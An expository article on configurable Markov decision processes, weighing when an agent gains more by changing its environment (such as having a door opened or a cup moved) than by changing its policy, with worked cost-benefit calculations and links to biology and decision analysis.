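# When an Agent Should Change Its Environment Rather Than Its Policy

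## Changing behaviour and changing the world

An agent can get better results by changing what it does or by changing its surroundings so that its actions achieve more. Research on AI planning, which works out courses of action in advance, has mostly studied the first approach. Silva, Melo and Veloso (2018), in *What If the World Were Different?*, introduced the second with an example from office robotics. A mobile robot is at its charging station when a user asks it to collect a package from an office. A door between the station and the office is normally shut, and the robot cannot open it. The user could open it, and might be glad to, since the robot would then arrive sooner. But the user usually does not know where the robot is, so will not open the door unless asked.

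In the smallest version of the example, the building has four cells arranged in a square. A is at the top left, with X1 to its right. B is directly below A, with X2 to its right. The door is between A and B, and the other passages are open. While the door is shut, the robot can go right to X1, down to X2 and left to B, which takes three steps. No other route is shorter, but if the door were open, the robot could go straight down to B in one step.

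### Three strategies for a creature

Animals face the same choice. David Kirsh's cognitive science essay *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996) lists three ways a creature can improve its fitness. It can adapt to its environment, migrate to a new one, or adapt the environment itself. The robot follows the first strategy when it walks round by X1 and X2. It would follow the second by working in a building with no door in the way, and the third by getting the door opened. Kirsh focuses on the third, and his examples include beavers that dam ponds and ants that farm aphids. Although this strategy can resemble migration, he distinguishes the two because a migrating animal chooses among habitats as they already are, rather than staying in the same region and changing it.

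Biologists have since drawn much the same distinctions under other names. *How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes niche conformance, in which an individual adjusts its own body or behaviour, from niche choice, in which it selects an environment, and niche construction, in which it changes the environment. The same problem can have more than one of these solutions. Some grasshopper species change their body colour to match the ground, while others look for ground that matches their colour. Animals also often combine the strategies. A bird has to choose a tree before it can build a nest there, and an animal that joins a social group changes the group by joining. Trappes and colleagues accept that some cases will be hard to classify.

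According to Kirsh, a creature might take up the third strategy, which looks the most laborious, because no single design suits every task. A body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be exceptionally agile on rocks as well. But if the fast runner can make a path through the rocks, the legs it already has become useful there too.

He added a second step, borrowed from economics. Suppose an animal already divides its time among its tasks as well as it can, so that one more minute of foraging would benefit it as much as one more minute of hiding from predators. It then gains nothing by shifting minutes from one task to the other. If its body and habits also stay the same, it can become better off only when one of its tasks yields more. That yield depends on the environment, so the animal has to move or redesign its surroundings. The robot at the shut door is in the same position once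 it has found the three-step route.

The premise about design is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews the evidence for pathogens, where a trade-off would mean that a virus able to infect many hosts does worse on each of them than a specialist does. Experiments have found such trade-offs in some systems, but far from all. Measured correlations between a virus's fitness on one host and its fitness on another have been negative, neutral and positive. Some trade-offs may go undetected because laboratory populations usually have abundant resources, which can mask them. Even without a trade-off, generalists may do worse because natural selection acts less steadily on traits that matter in only some of their environments, and harmful mutations can build up. *Jack of All Trades, Master of All* (Barkae, Scharf and colleagues,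 2012) tested for a trade-off in antlions, insects whose larvae dig pits to trap prey. It compared a species that lives in many soils with one restricted to light soils, and found a positive association between breadth of habitat and foraging performance. The comparison covers only two species, but it is a counterexample to any strict rule that generalists perform worse.

Kirsh's argument works with a weaker premise than the one he states, namely that a particular creature, when it has to choose, does worse in its present surroundings than it would in altered ones and cannot easily rebuild itself. A robot without an arm meets that condition, whatever is true of viruses. But the weaker premise gives no general reason to think that redesigning the world is better than improving the agent, since somebody could fit the robot with an arm.

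### The robot's problem as a Markov decision process

Comparing the two routes to improvement requires a model that includes both. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents repeated choice using states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Silva and colleagues specify each part for the door example.

The states are the four cells the robot can occupy. Its actions are up, down, left, right and stay. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Most transitions here are certain. For example, "right" from A always leads to X1. If the robot tries to move into an obstacle, it stays where it is, so when the door is shut, "down" from A leads back to A with probability 1.

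Rewards are numbers that express the task. The robot receives −1 for every action in every cell, except that staying at B brings 0, so it loses the fewest points by reaching B quickly. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 0.9, a point lost on the next step counts as 0.9 of a point, and one lost on the step after that as 0.81.

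A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The robot's three-step route corresponds to the policy "right at A, down at X1, left at X2, stay at B". The value of a policy from a given starting state is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

$$v^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(x_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;x_0=x\right]$$

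Here π is the policy, *x* the starting state, and *r* the reward for taking action *a* in state *x* at time *t*. Solving an MDP means finding a policy whose value from every state is at least as high as that of every other policy.

In this model the door exists only as a few transition probabilities. Opening it makes "down" from A lead to B but doesn't change the cells, actions or rewards. Silva and colleagues also allow the door to be partly open. Their parameter θ is how far open it is, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and the robot can get through in either direction with probability θ. Each value of θ is a configuration, one possible setting of the world with its own transition probabilities. A world change deliberately alters those probabilities, while policy adaptation improves the policy without altering them.

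Transition probabilities, however, describe the agent as well as its surroundings, because they measure what happens when that particular agent tries an action. If the robot learned to push doors open, its chance of getting from A to B by "down" would rise even though the door had not changed. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) examines how a robot should divide a limited practice budget among its skills, and the transition probabilities in its model depend on that division.

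### The fixed world is an assumption

Ordinary planning takes the transition probabilities as given and searches only among policies. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the typical assumption that the environment's dynamics are fixed and out of the agent's control. Silva (2020), in *Counterfactual MDPs*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the work on the door, describes the agent as assuming that the environment changes only as a direct result of its own actions. The robot's actions change which cell it is in, but none of them affects where "down" from A will take it.

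Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives, still usually assumes a given environment, as Lu, Hassibi and colleagues observe in *Learn to Change the World* (2025). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments that developers build for AI agents, reports that research has traditionally treated environments as fixed and passive. As an alternative, it describes environments whose tasks and rules adjust as the agent's abilities grow. This differs from an agent changing its surroundings for its own ends.

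A Markov decision process (MDP) needs a set of transition probabilities, but its definition doesn't require that set to be the only one available. Before 2018, researchers had already relaxed the assumption that the environment is fixed. Metelli and colleagues describe one line of work in which the probabilities are known only imprecisely and another in which they change over time. In both, the agent has to deal with the probabilities it encounters and cannot choose them.

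Economics and the study of animal behaviour make a parallel assumption, and the reason for it is clearer there. Kirsh points out that in standard microeconomics a single firm cannot change the price of its materials, the market price of its product or the available methods of production. Similarly, a single predator cannot much affect the number of prey. Firms or predators can do these things collectively, but each is too small to have much effect alone. The assumption is a sensible approximation for a small firm in a large market, but a poor one for a robot in an office, where the route depends on a single door that one person could open.

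There is also a practical reason to consider the policy first. Metelli and colleagues remark in a footnote that modifying the environment is generally more expensive and more constrained than modifying the policy. A driver can brake earlier for free, whereas a different engine costs money and only certain engines will fit. This justifies treating policy adaptation as the default, but an agent should still consider changing the environment, because the more expensive change can also bring a larger benefit.

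### When a world change is the better choice

The question can now be put precisely: given what each costs, when does a world change followed by the best policy for the new world beat the best policy for the old one? Let θ₀ stand for the original configuration. The value of a configuration, J(θ), is the expected discounted reward of the best policy in that configuration, averaged over the states in which the agent might start. The modification cost, C(θ), is what it costs to move the world from θ₀ to θ. If leaving the world alone costs nothing, a change to θ is worth making when

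$$J(\theta)-C(\theta)>J(\theta_0)$$

and the best configuration is the one with the largest J(θ) − C(θ), which is the quantity that Silva and colleagues maximise. For the robot, the left side is the value of the one-step route less the cost of getting the door opened, and the right side is the value of the three-step route.

Both sides of the comparison use the best policy for their own world. This matters because if the user opens the door but the robot keeps its old policy, the robot still goes right, down and left, and takes as long as before. The opposite mismatch is worse, because a robot that follows the open-door policy while the door is shut tries "down" from A for ever and loses a point each time. Metelli and colleagues similarly warn that a policy learned in a poor configuration may perform badly in the best one, and that a poor policy can misdirect the search for a good configuration.

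The inequality leaves out what the agent loses while finding the new policy. This loss hardly matters on a map of four cells, but it may be large for an agent that has to learn by trial and error in each new world it enters. A fair comparison would subtract it from the left side, and subtract the loss from any further learning in the old world from the right.

Whether an agent should change its environment also depends on its policy space, the set of policies it is able to carry out. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019) argues that the best configuration of an environment is closely tied to the agent's policy space. For example, a robot without arms might gain a good deal from a user who opens the door, while a robot that could work the handle itself would gain little.

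Two groups arrived at this problem separately in 2018. Metelli and colleagues introduced the configurable MDP, in which the environment's configuration is chosen as well as the policy. They look for the best pair within a set of available configurations, but as Silva and colleagues note, their model includes no penalty for changing the configuration. Roboticists had come close earlier, with robots that ask people for help and motion planners that alter the layout of a space. Planning researchers had also come close, with programs that, when they find no plan, propose a different world in which one exists. Cognitive science and biology have supplied most of the examples from nature.

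These fields differ over who makes the change. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, a supervisor rearranges the products in a supermarket to make the customers, who are the agents, more satisfied. Lu and colleagues have the agent make the change itself. Their robot has to cross a fast river, and a strong enough current will probably sweep it away however well it steers. It can instead put down stepping stones, though some may wash away before it has used them.

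## When a change to the world differs from an ordinary action

A robot that lays its own stepping stones casts doubt on the distinction between changing the world and acting in it, because laying a stone is an action, just as taking a step is. Similarly, opening a door is an action, and whether the door is open is part of the building's state. A modeller who included such actions and states from the start would never need to alter the transition probabilities, and looking for a better world would be part of looking for a better policy.

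### Folding the world into the state

A short construction makes this objection exact. Take a configurable MDP with finitely many configurations, and replace each state *x* with pairs (*x*, θ) that record both where the agent is and which configuration the world is in. Ordinary actions move the agent as they would in that configuration, and leave the configuration as it was:

$$P\big((y,\theta)\mid(x,\theta),a\big)=P_\theta(y\mid x,a)$$

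Then, for each configuration θ′, we add an action that leads from (*x*, θ) to (*x*, θ′), with the penalty for the change as a negative reward. The transition probabilities between these pairs are fixed, so the result is an ordinary MDP. For the robot, four cells and two door positions make eight states. "Open" becomes a sixth action, leading from (A, shut) to (A, open), and "down" then leads to (B, open). Opening the door is now the first step of a two-step route, which the agent can compare with the three-step route through X1 and X2.

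The enlarged model is more permissive than the original, because the agent can switch configurations halfway through a task. Silva, Farina and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Analysis of Configurable MDPs*, describe the adjustable features of the world as controllable only before planning begins. One extra starting state restores that restriction. The only actions there are choices of configuration, and there are no such choices afterwards. Choosing θ costs γC(θ) and puts the agent into world θ, in a starting cell drawn at random in the usual way. Everything that follows comes one step later than it otherwise would, so it is worth γJ(θ), and the total is

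$$\gamma\,\big(J(\theta)-C(\theta)\big)$$

As long as γ is above zero, the configuration with the largest J(θ) − C(θ) is still the best choice. So with finitely many configurations, a configurable MDP is a special case of an ordinary MDP.

Silva, Farina and colleagues cite work from 2017 that treats redesigning an environment as a planning problem and includes the world's dynamics in the state. Similarly, Biedenkapp (2026) reports in *Contextual Intelligence* that reinforcement learning researchers commonly add a description of the environment, such as a robot's payload, to the state that the policy takes as input. The results of adding this description vary with the learning algorithm.

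### What the enlarged model costs

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of doors. K doors, each open or shut, have 2^K configurations, and the enlarged model must include a copy of the building for each. With ten doors there are 1,024 copies, so a building of 100 cells becomes a model with 102,400 states. With twenty doors, the model has more than 100 million. If the doors can also be partly open, no finite list can cover every configuration.

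Silva and colleagues give this growth as one reason not to add "world-changing" actions to the agent's repertoire. A change lasts only if the state records it, and every recorded change multiplies the number of states. Continuous changes would require an MDP with continuous states and actions, which is much harder to solve. Silva and colleagues instead keep the original states and describe the world separately, with one number for each door.

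That shortens the description of the problem but doesn't necessarily make it easy to solve. If the robot can have doors opened only before it sets out, the enlarged model splits into 1,024 floors that the robot can't move between. Solving the model means solving each floor and comparing the results. A method that searches over the ten numbers may examine far fewer floors, but it can miss the best one.

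Silva, Farina and colleagues proved that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Finding the best configuration is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which variables must be assigned true or false so that every clause, each a choice of three alternatives, is true. They turn each clause into a short chain of states and each variable into one adjustable probability, which appears in every chain where the variable occurs. A configuration in which the agent never fails exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The agent has only one action, which leaves no policy to find, and changing the world carries no penalty, so all the difficulty comes from choosing the configuration.

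The growth argument is therefore a good practical reason to keep the configuration out of the state, but it doesn't show that opening a door differs in kind from walking down a corridor.

### Changes that someone else makes

Silva and colleagues also object that an "open" action would credit the robot with an ability it lacks, and that the original task does not need such an action. But the robot can ask a user to open the door, so a modeller can replace "open" with "ask", an action that leads from (A, shut) to (A, open) with the probability that the user responds. Silva and colleagues themselves call enlisting a user a "reach-out action". The task can be done without asking, but that does not rule out the action, since an MDP may contain any number of actions that its best policy never uses.

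It does matter, as the objection suggests, that another person decides whether the door opens. Metelli (2022), in *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two cases. In the first, a racing driver and a track engineer who adjusts the car both want a fast lap. They share one reward, so the best car and the best driving can be found together by maximising it. In the second, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves to make customers buy more, but the customers may want to find a few items quickly and leave. The owner and the customers have separate rewards, and no single MDP has a policy that is best for both. Metelli uses game theory for this case, and the appropriate solution depends on whether the customers know that someone is arranging the shelves to influence them.

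This is a difference in kind, but it comes from the second set of aims, not from shelves being part of the world. It could also arise if a colleague offered to carry the package for the robot, since the colleague might have their own aims, even though nobody would have altered the building. But if the user at the door reliably opens it nine times in ten, the robot can treat that as another transition probability.

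### Inside and outside a task

Kirsh distinguishes a change to the world from an ordinary action by whether it changes the structure of the task. He represents a task as a directed graph, in which points are states, arrows are actions, and some states count as finishing the task. A bird that adds a twig to a half-built nest follows one of the arrows. Other actions change the graph itself. New Caledonian crows bite twigs into hooks to get insects they couldn't otherwise reach, so the hook adds new arrows to the task of catching insects.

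Kirsh offers three criteria for deciding which actions belong inside a task. The action must measurably affect the time, energy or number of moves that the task takes. It must not be as general as breathing, which supports everything the animal does. And it must not be a quirk of one animal, like whisker-twitching that helps a particular cat hunt but wouldn't help another. He considers these conditions necessary and sufficient. But opening the door meets all three, because it shortens the delivery, isn't a background condition, and would help any robot making the same trip. By Kirsh's own criteria, it therefore belongs inside the task, and so does clearing a path through rocks, which he counts as redesign.

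Kirsh also gives the example of a lion stalking a herd. Attacking at once has an expected value of 4.5. If the lion first climbs a hill to see how the herd is spread out, the expected value rises to 5, so the climb is worthwhile if making it loses the lion less than 0.5. Kirsh doesn't count the climb as part of the task of hunting, because he sees no natural place to stop if such actions are included. A stroll after a kill, over ground where the lion never hunts, might also teach it something useful for later hunts, but few people would call that hunting.

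The argument shows that a modeller has to draw a boundary but gives little guidance on where. The comparison between 5 and 4.5 is also the same on either side of the boundary. Kirsh concedes much of this. He calls the task environment a theoretical construct, judged by how well it explains behaviour, and accepts that if exploration is part of the task, the climb is just a sensible move within it.

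Kirsh's boundary also differs from the one between changing the world and adapting a policy. On his account, a beaver that rejects a difficult stream acts outside the task of building a dam, although it leaves the stream unchanged. In MDP terms, the beaver has changed which states it starts from but not the transition probabilities. The boundary is useful because it draws attention to effects beyond the task at hand. Chimpanzees leave good nutcracking stones where they will be handy next time, but Kirsh notes that a stone left lying about might also alert predators, a danger that a model of nutcracking alone would miss.

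### When the change reaches the agent

So far the decision-maker has stayed the same. After the door opens, the robot still has the same sensors and the same way of choosing what to do. Miles (2021) drops that assumption in the master's thesis *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*. In this model, an agent consists of a set of actions, a set of sensors and a "brain", which is its learning rule and memory. At each step the brain receives the sensors' readings, picks an action and may update itself. The environment then changes, and the change can add, remove or alter any part of any agent.

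A modeller can still represent new sensors and actuators by enlarging the state. When a robot picks up a camera, the modeller can move it to a second copy of the state space, where everything works as before except that its observations are richer. When the robot gains an arm, the modeller can move it to a copy where an action that used to do nothing now has an effect. Miles calls the camera model "ontologically problematic", because the robot has supposedly moved to an entirely separate set of states while its actions work just as they did. This is a fair complaint about how natural the model is, but it doesn't show that an enlarged model fails, because the copies can still give the right probabilities.

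Changes to the learning rule cause deeper problems, as Miles found in experiments on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent earned a reward each time it reached a goal, but one cell held "whisky", which permanently raised its exploration rate, the share of moves it made at random, to 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation, failed to avoid the whisky. Miles then added "java", which returned the exploration rate to 0.05, and the same method learned to take the java and avoid the whisky, because its table was still intact. Finally, Miles added "soap", which wiped the table. Q-learning again failed to earn much reward, because touching the soap erased anything the agent had learned about avoiding it.

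Miles also built an agent that tests each modification on a copy of itself for a fixed period and accepts it only if the copy earns more reward. This agent learned to avoid soap because its own table was never at risk, though it also had the advantage of extra sensors that identified which cells would modify it. It also made mistakes. In one run it drank the whisky because its copy had been lucky, and it consistently refused a camera that would have let it see farther because the larger table the camera required could not settle within the trial period.

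A modeller could include the table in the state too, with a separate state for every possible set of entries. But the rule that chooses actions would then also be part of the state, and nothing outside it would be left to choose. Miles observes that such a closed system can be treated as a Markov chain, a process that has transition probabilities but no decisions. A designer could still compare learning rules to start the system with, but the chain itself contains no policy to improve. Nobody can ask whether to change the policy or the world until they have marked off part of the system as the agent. The difference in kind is therefore between changes that leave the decision-maker intact and changes that alter it. Even in Miles's model, rewards arrive through a channel that nothing in the environment can tamper with.

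### A test for the modeller

When a change leaves the decision-maker intact, the modeller can treat it either as an action or as a choice of configuration. The better treatment depends on who makes the change, when they make it, how long it lasts and how many tasks it affects.

If the agent makes the change itself, it is usually simplest to model the change as an extra action. If a helper makes it, the agent's action is a request, with a probability of success and a delay. That works while the helper behaves predictably, but a helper who pursues a different reward and adapts to the agent needs to be modeled as another player in a game.

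The state must include any change that can happen during the task, because the best action may depend on it, but it can omit changes that can happen only before the task begins. Biedenkapp illustrates the danger of leaving out needed information with an agent that chooses between 0 and 1 and earns a reward only if its choice differs from a hidden number, also 0 or 1. Without seeing that number, the agent can't tell which choice is right. A robot at A faces much the same problem if it doesn't know whether the door is open.

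How long a change lasts matters separately from who causes it. Biedenkapp divides features of the environment into those imposed on the agent, which mostly stay constant but sometimes jump, and those driven by the agent, which drift gradually, as when a battery runs down. A door opened at a robot's request fits neither description, since the robot causes the change and it happens all at once. If the door swings shut after each passage, opening it is like any other step on the route, but if someone wedges it open for a month, recording its position in every state adds nothing. Stepping stones that may wash away fall in between, and Lu and colleagues handle them with a two-level model.

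Finally, a change that serves many tasks needs a model that covers them all. The open door saves the robot two steps on each delivery, or 100 steps over fifty deliveries, but a model of one delivery would weigh the full effort of opening it against a saving of only two steps. That model would also leave out anyone whose work suffers while the door is open. So when the robot presses a button to get through a self-closing door, its modeller can simply add an action. When the robot asks the user each morning to leave the door open all day, it is better to treat the open door as a configuration and count the effort of opening it once against the steps saved over the whole day.

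## Calculating whether a change is worth its cost

Once a modeller treats the door as part of the configuration, the robot can follow the rule already given. Among the configurations that somebody could bring about, it chooses the one with the highest score, J(θ) − C(θ). The original configuration, θ₀, is one of these and has C(θ₀) = 0, so the best score can never be lower than J(θ₀). The algorithm that Silva and colleagues use starts with θ₀ as its answer and replaces it only when another configuration scores strictly higher, so it leaves the world unchanged when the best alternative only ties with θ₀.

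The subtraction makes sense only if J and C are in the same unit. In the door example, the unit is one point, which is the penalty for a step taken now. A cost of 1.5 therefore means getting the door opened is as bad as taking one and a half extra steps now. The robot incurs C once, before it sets out, so the discount factor doesn't reduce it.

### The door when it is shut and when it is open

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the robot loses 1, 0.9 and 0.81 points on the three steps through X1 and X2, so J is −2.71 while the door is shut. With the door open, the robot takes one step and J is −1. Opening the door is therefore worth up to 1.71 points for a single trip from A.

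For a discount factor γ, the gain is γ + γ² points, because the open door saves the second and third steps but not the first. The gain is 1.97 points when γ is 0.99 and 0.75 when γ is 0.5. The savings come late in the trip, so they are worth less to an agent that gives little weight to later rewards.

The gain also depends on where the robot starts. In their larger experiments, Silva and colleagues let the agent start in any cell with equal probability. On the four-cell map, this makes the average gain a quarter of 1.71, or about 0.43, because only a robot starting at A benefits from the door. X1 is two steps from B with or without the door, and X2 is one step away. Silva and colleagues set the cost of opening a door at about 0.25 for a map of this size, which leaves a net gain of 0.18 and raises the best score from −1.40 to −1.23.

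The values of several changes do not simply add up. In a corridor ten cells long, with a wall between its two rows, one adjustable door raised the score from −5.61 to −3.86, after costs. Allowing up to five doors brought no further improvement. The figures are consistent with a first door right beside the goal, which would already give every cell its shortest possible route. In the taxi problem, however, a standard test in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger in a small maze, the score rose from 80.13 to 82.66 with one adjustable door and to 89.88 with five. A list that gives the cost and benefit of each change separately can therefore mislead an agent considering more than one.

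### A door that is partly open

Recall that the robot gets through a partly open door with probability θ on each attempt. If it keeps trying "down" from A, each attempt costs a point. With probability 1 − θ the robot is then back where it started, one step later. The value *v* of this policy satisfies

$$v=-1+\gamma(1-\theta)\,v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\theta)}$$

At γ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.1 + 0.9θ. The robot can always go round instead, so the value of the configuration is the better of the two:

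$$J(\theta)=\max\left\{-2.71,\;-\frac{1}{0.1+0.9\,\theta}\right\}$$

The two policies are equally good when 0.1 + 0.9θ equals 1/2.71, or 0.369, so θ is 0.299. Below that, the robot's best policy ignores the door, so opening it a little is worth nothing. Silva and colleagues point out that such flat regions may be common, since they occur whenever the best policy relies on actions the change does not affect.

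Without discounting, the threshold would be one third, because at that probability the robot would need three attempts on average, and the long way round always takes three steps. Discounting lowers the threshold slightly because the later attempts in an unlucky run at the door, which may last ten steps, count for less.

### Subtracting the cost

Now suppose that opening the door costs *k*θ, so that every extra bit of opening costs the same. Where the robot uses the door, a small increase in θ raises J at the rate

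$$\frac{0.9}{(0.1+0.9\,\theta)^2}$$

This rate is about 6.6 at the threshold and falls to 0.9 when the door is fully open. If *k* is 0.9 or less, every further bit of opening past the threshold is worth its price, so the door should be fully open or not open at all, and at that price fully open wins. For a larger *k*, the best opening to use is the one at which the rate equals *k*:

$$\theta=\frac{\sqrt{0.9/k}-0.1}{0.9}$$

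This is the best opening among those the robot would use, but it is worth making only if its score is higher than −2.71, the score for leaving the door shut.

| Cost rate *k* | Best opening to use | J(θ) | C(θ) | J(θ) − C(θ) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.000 | 0.500 | −1.500 | Open fully |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −1.291 | 1.124 | −2.415 | Open three quarters |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | −1.414 | 1.214 | −2.628 | Open two thirds |
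| 2.0 | 0.63 | −1.491 | 1.268 | −2.759 | Leave shut |

At *k* = 1.5 the best opening has a net value of −2.42, about 0.29 better than going round. Opening the door fully scores −2.5, a smaller improvement. At *k* = 1.8 full opening scores −2.8, which is worse than going round, but opening the door two thirds of the way is still worthwhile. As *k* rises further, the best opening shrinks to about 0.65, then drops straight to zero at a *k* of about 1.92, where leaving the door shut becomes the better choice.

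The best choice depends on how the cost grows as the door opens, as well as on the total cost. The formula that Silva and colleagues use for their mazes is close to a fixed cost for each door, reaching nearly 99 per cent of its full amount when the door is only a twentieth open. With a fixed cost, the robot should have the door opened completely if the cost is below 1.71, and otherwise not at all. A fixed cost probably describes real doors better, since most of the effort goes into getting somebody to the handle.

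Some costs continue for as long as the change does. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes these by letting each step's cost depend on the environment's design. If heat lost through an open door cost 0.1 points per step forever, the discounted total would be 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or one point, and the robot's gain would fall from 1.71 to 0.71.

In one version of Lu and colleagues' model, the agent maximises its long-run reward while keeping the total cost of its changes within a budget, instead of subtracting that cost. The two rules can lead to different decisions. With *k* at 1.5 and a budget of 0.5, having the door opened by a third would use the whole budget and raise J from −2.71 to −2.5. The robot should make this change under the budget rule, even though it gains only 0.21 at a cost of 0.5. That is reasonable if the budget has no other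 use, as with a maintenance allowance that lapses at the end of the year, but wasteful if the robot or its owner could keep what is left over.

### How much of the gain depends on a new policy

Part of what a change is worth may arrive without the agent doing anything differently. Write V(θ, π) for the value of policy π in configuration θ, π₀ for the best policy in the original world, and π_θ for the best policy in the new one. Then

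$$J(\theta)-J(\theta_0)=\underbrace{V(\theta,\pi_0)-V(\theta_0,\pi_0)}_{\text{old policy, new world}}+\underbrace{V(\theta,\pi_\theta)-V(\theta,\pi_0)}_{\text{re-optimising}}$$

For the door, four numbers are enough:

| Policy from A | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Right, down, left | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Down | −10 | −1 |

The old policy never uses the door and earns −2.71 in both worlds, so the first part of the gain is zero. All 1.71 points of the gain come from re-optimising the policy. Changing only the policy would lead to a discounted loss of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten points.

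Economists call two changes complements when each is worth more if the other is made too. Here, opening the door is worth nothing if the robot keeps its old policy and nine points if it heads straight down. Switching to the new policy loses 7.29 points if the door is closed and gains 1.71 if it is open. Whoever opens the door must therefore also make sure the robot learns of it and replans, which takes computation or practice that J does not include.

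Other changes help even if the robot doesn't adapt its policy. Suppose the passage from X1 to X2 were slippery, so that "down" from X1 worked only half the time. With the door shut, the robot's value from A would be −3.37. Drying the floor would raise it back to −2.71, a gain of 0.66, and the robot would follow the same route as before.

The first part can also be negative. If the door swung outwards and blocked the way from A to X1, a robot with the old policy would try "right" forever and never collect the ten points. The first part would then be −7.29 points, and the second part, the gain from re-optimising, would be 9. The second part is never negative, because π_θ is by definition at least as good as the old policy in the new world.

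We can therefore test a change by running the old policy in the changed environment. This gives a lower limit on what the change is worth. If that limit exceeds the cost, the change is worth making, and nobody needs to work out the new policy first. A poor result doesn't show that the change isn't worth making, because the agent may need a new policy to benefit from it. For example, if an office propped the door open for a week and deliveries were no faster, the robot might still have been going the long way round.

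The order of the changes is a matter of choice. Changing the policy before the world would split the same 1.71 points into −7.29 and +9. Metelli and colleagues avoid choosing an order by measuring each change against the original policy and world. They add the two one-step advantages, subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the changes, and prove that the true gain is at least this large. For the door, this lower bound is correct but uninformative. A robot that tries the shut door once and then goes round scores −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44, which is 0.73 worse than going round directly. Opening the door under the old policy adds nothing, so the bound is negative even before the penalty, although the true gain is 1.71.

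Metelli and colleagues also give a version that evaluates both changes together. Its advantage term for the door is the full 1.71, but the penalty for so abrupt a change is about 15 points. The penalty is this large partly because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, 2024) uses a measure that accounts for this distance, because some of the usual measures reach their maximum whenever two sets of outcomes do not overlap, as when one robot is certain to go to X1 and another is certain to go to B. The new bounds require rewards, policies and transition probabilities to vary smoothly from state to state, which may not hold in a building full of walls.

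### Moving a cup

Silva and colleagues also applied the rule to a robot trained to pour water into a cup at one position. Here the configuration θ is the cup's position. The robot can quit, which loses five points, or pour, which loses one point plus another nine if it fails. Its chance of success is 1 when the cup is at the trained position and decreases with distance from it along a bell-shaped curve. They estimated the trained position and the width of the curve from six pours by a real robot.

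Without discounting, pouring is better than quitting when the chance of failure is below four ninths. If the cup is so far away that the chance is higher, the robot quits and loses five points. Moving the cup slightly closer doesn't help if the chance of failure stays above four ninths, because the robot still quits. A slightly open door doesn't help the robot at A for the same reason.

The penalty for moving the cup was β times the distance, and the researchers varied β. The average value across the 12 starting positions they tried was about −4.57. That is close to the −5 for quitting, so the robot could make little use of its skill.

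| Cost weight β | Average J after the change | Average rise in J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 3.57 |
| 5 | −2.55 | 2.02 |
| 10 | −3.73 | 0.84 |

When there was no penalty for moving the cup, it always ended up where the robot was sure to succeed. As the weight on the penalty rose, the algorithm moved the cup less far and accepted a larger risk of spilling. At a weight of 10, it left two of the 12 cups where they were, because the penalty for moving them to a position where pouring was worth trying would have exceeded the gain.

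These averages are values of J before subtracting the cost of the move, so they overstate how much better off the robot was. It is unclear by how much, but the average cost cannot have exceeded the average rise in J, which was 0.84 points at a weight of 10, because the algorithm keeps the original position unless another scores higher. All the values come from the fitted model and depend on the bell-shaped curve being accurate at positions where the robot had never poured.

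### The most that a change could be worth

Calculating J for every possible change can be laborious. Decision analysts can rule out some changes more quickly by using the value of control. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) define this as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. They credit the measure to James Matheson's 1990 work.

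The value of controlling a variable is the largest J(θ) − J(θ₀) over all configurations that differ from θ₀ only in how that variable behaves, with C set to zero. For the door's position it is 1.71 points, so any change that affects only the door can't be worth more than that on a single trip. We can therefore reject a motor with a C of two points for one trip without further calculation, though its total benefit over many trips might exceed C. For the cups, the value of controlling the position was 3.57 points, the average rise in J when C was zero for moving them.

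The limit holds because the wizard may choose any rule for setting the variable, including every rule that a real intervention could produce. The original rule is also among the choices, so the value of control can't be negative either. Real interventions usually achieve less, because a user may refuse to open the door or take a long time to arrive, and a motor may jam. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, warn that perfect control can be very valuable even when somewhat imperfect control is worth little. This is partly true of the door. An opening of 0.9 gives 1.61 of the 1.71 points and an opening of 0.5 gives 0.89, but an opening of 0.29 gives none.

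There is also a limit to how much an agent should give up for information, as distinct from control. Suppose the door is open on one day in five and the robot can't see it from A. Going round scores −2.71, while trying the door first and going round if it is shut averages −2.95, so the robot goes round every day. A camera that showed the door's position would raise the average to −2.37, because the robot could use the door on the days when it was open. The camera is therefore worth at most 0.34 points per trip, compared with 1.71 for control of the door.

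The gap between the value of control and the value of information can be much narrower. artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control* describes a network in which an agent may get a report of people leaving a building, either because of a fire or because somebody tampered with the alarm. The agent must decide whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. Its best policy is worth −22.6. Knowing about any tampering before both decisions would raise that to −20.9, and controlling the tampering would raise it to −20.7. A perfect tampering sensor would therefore provide most of the benefit of controlling the tampering.

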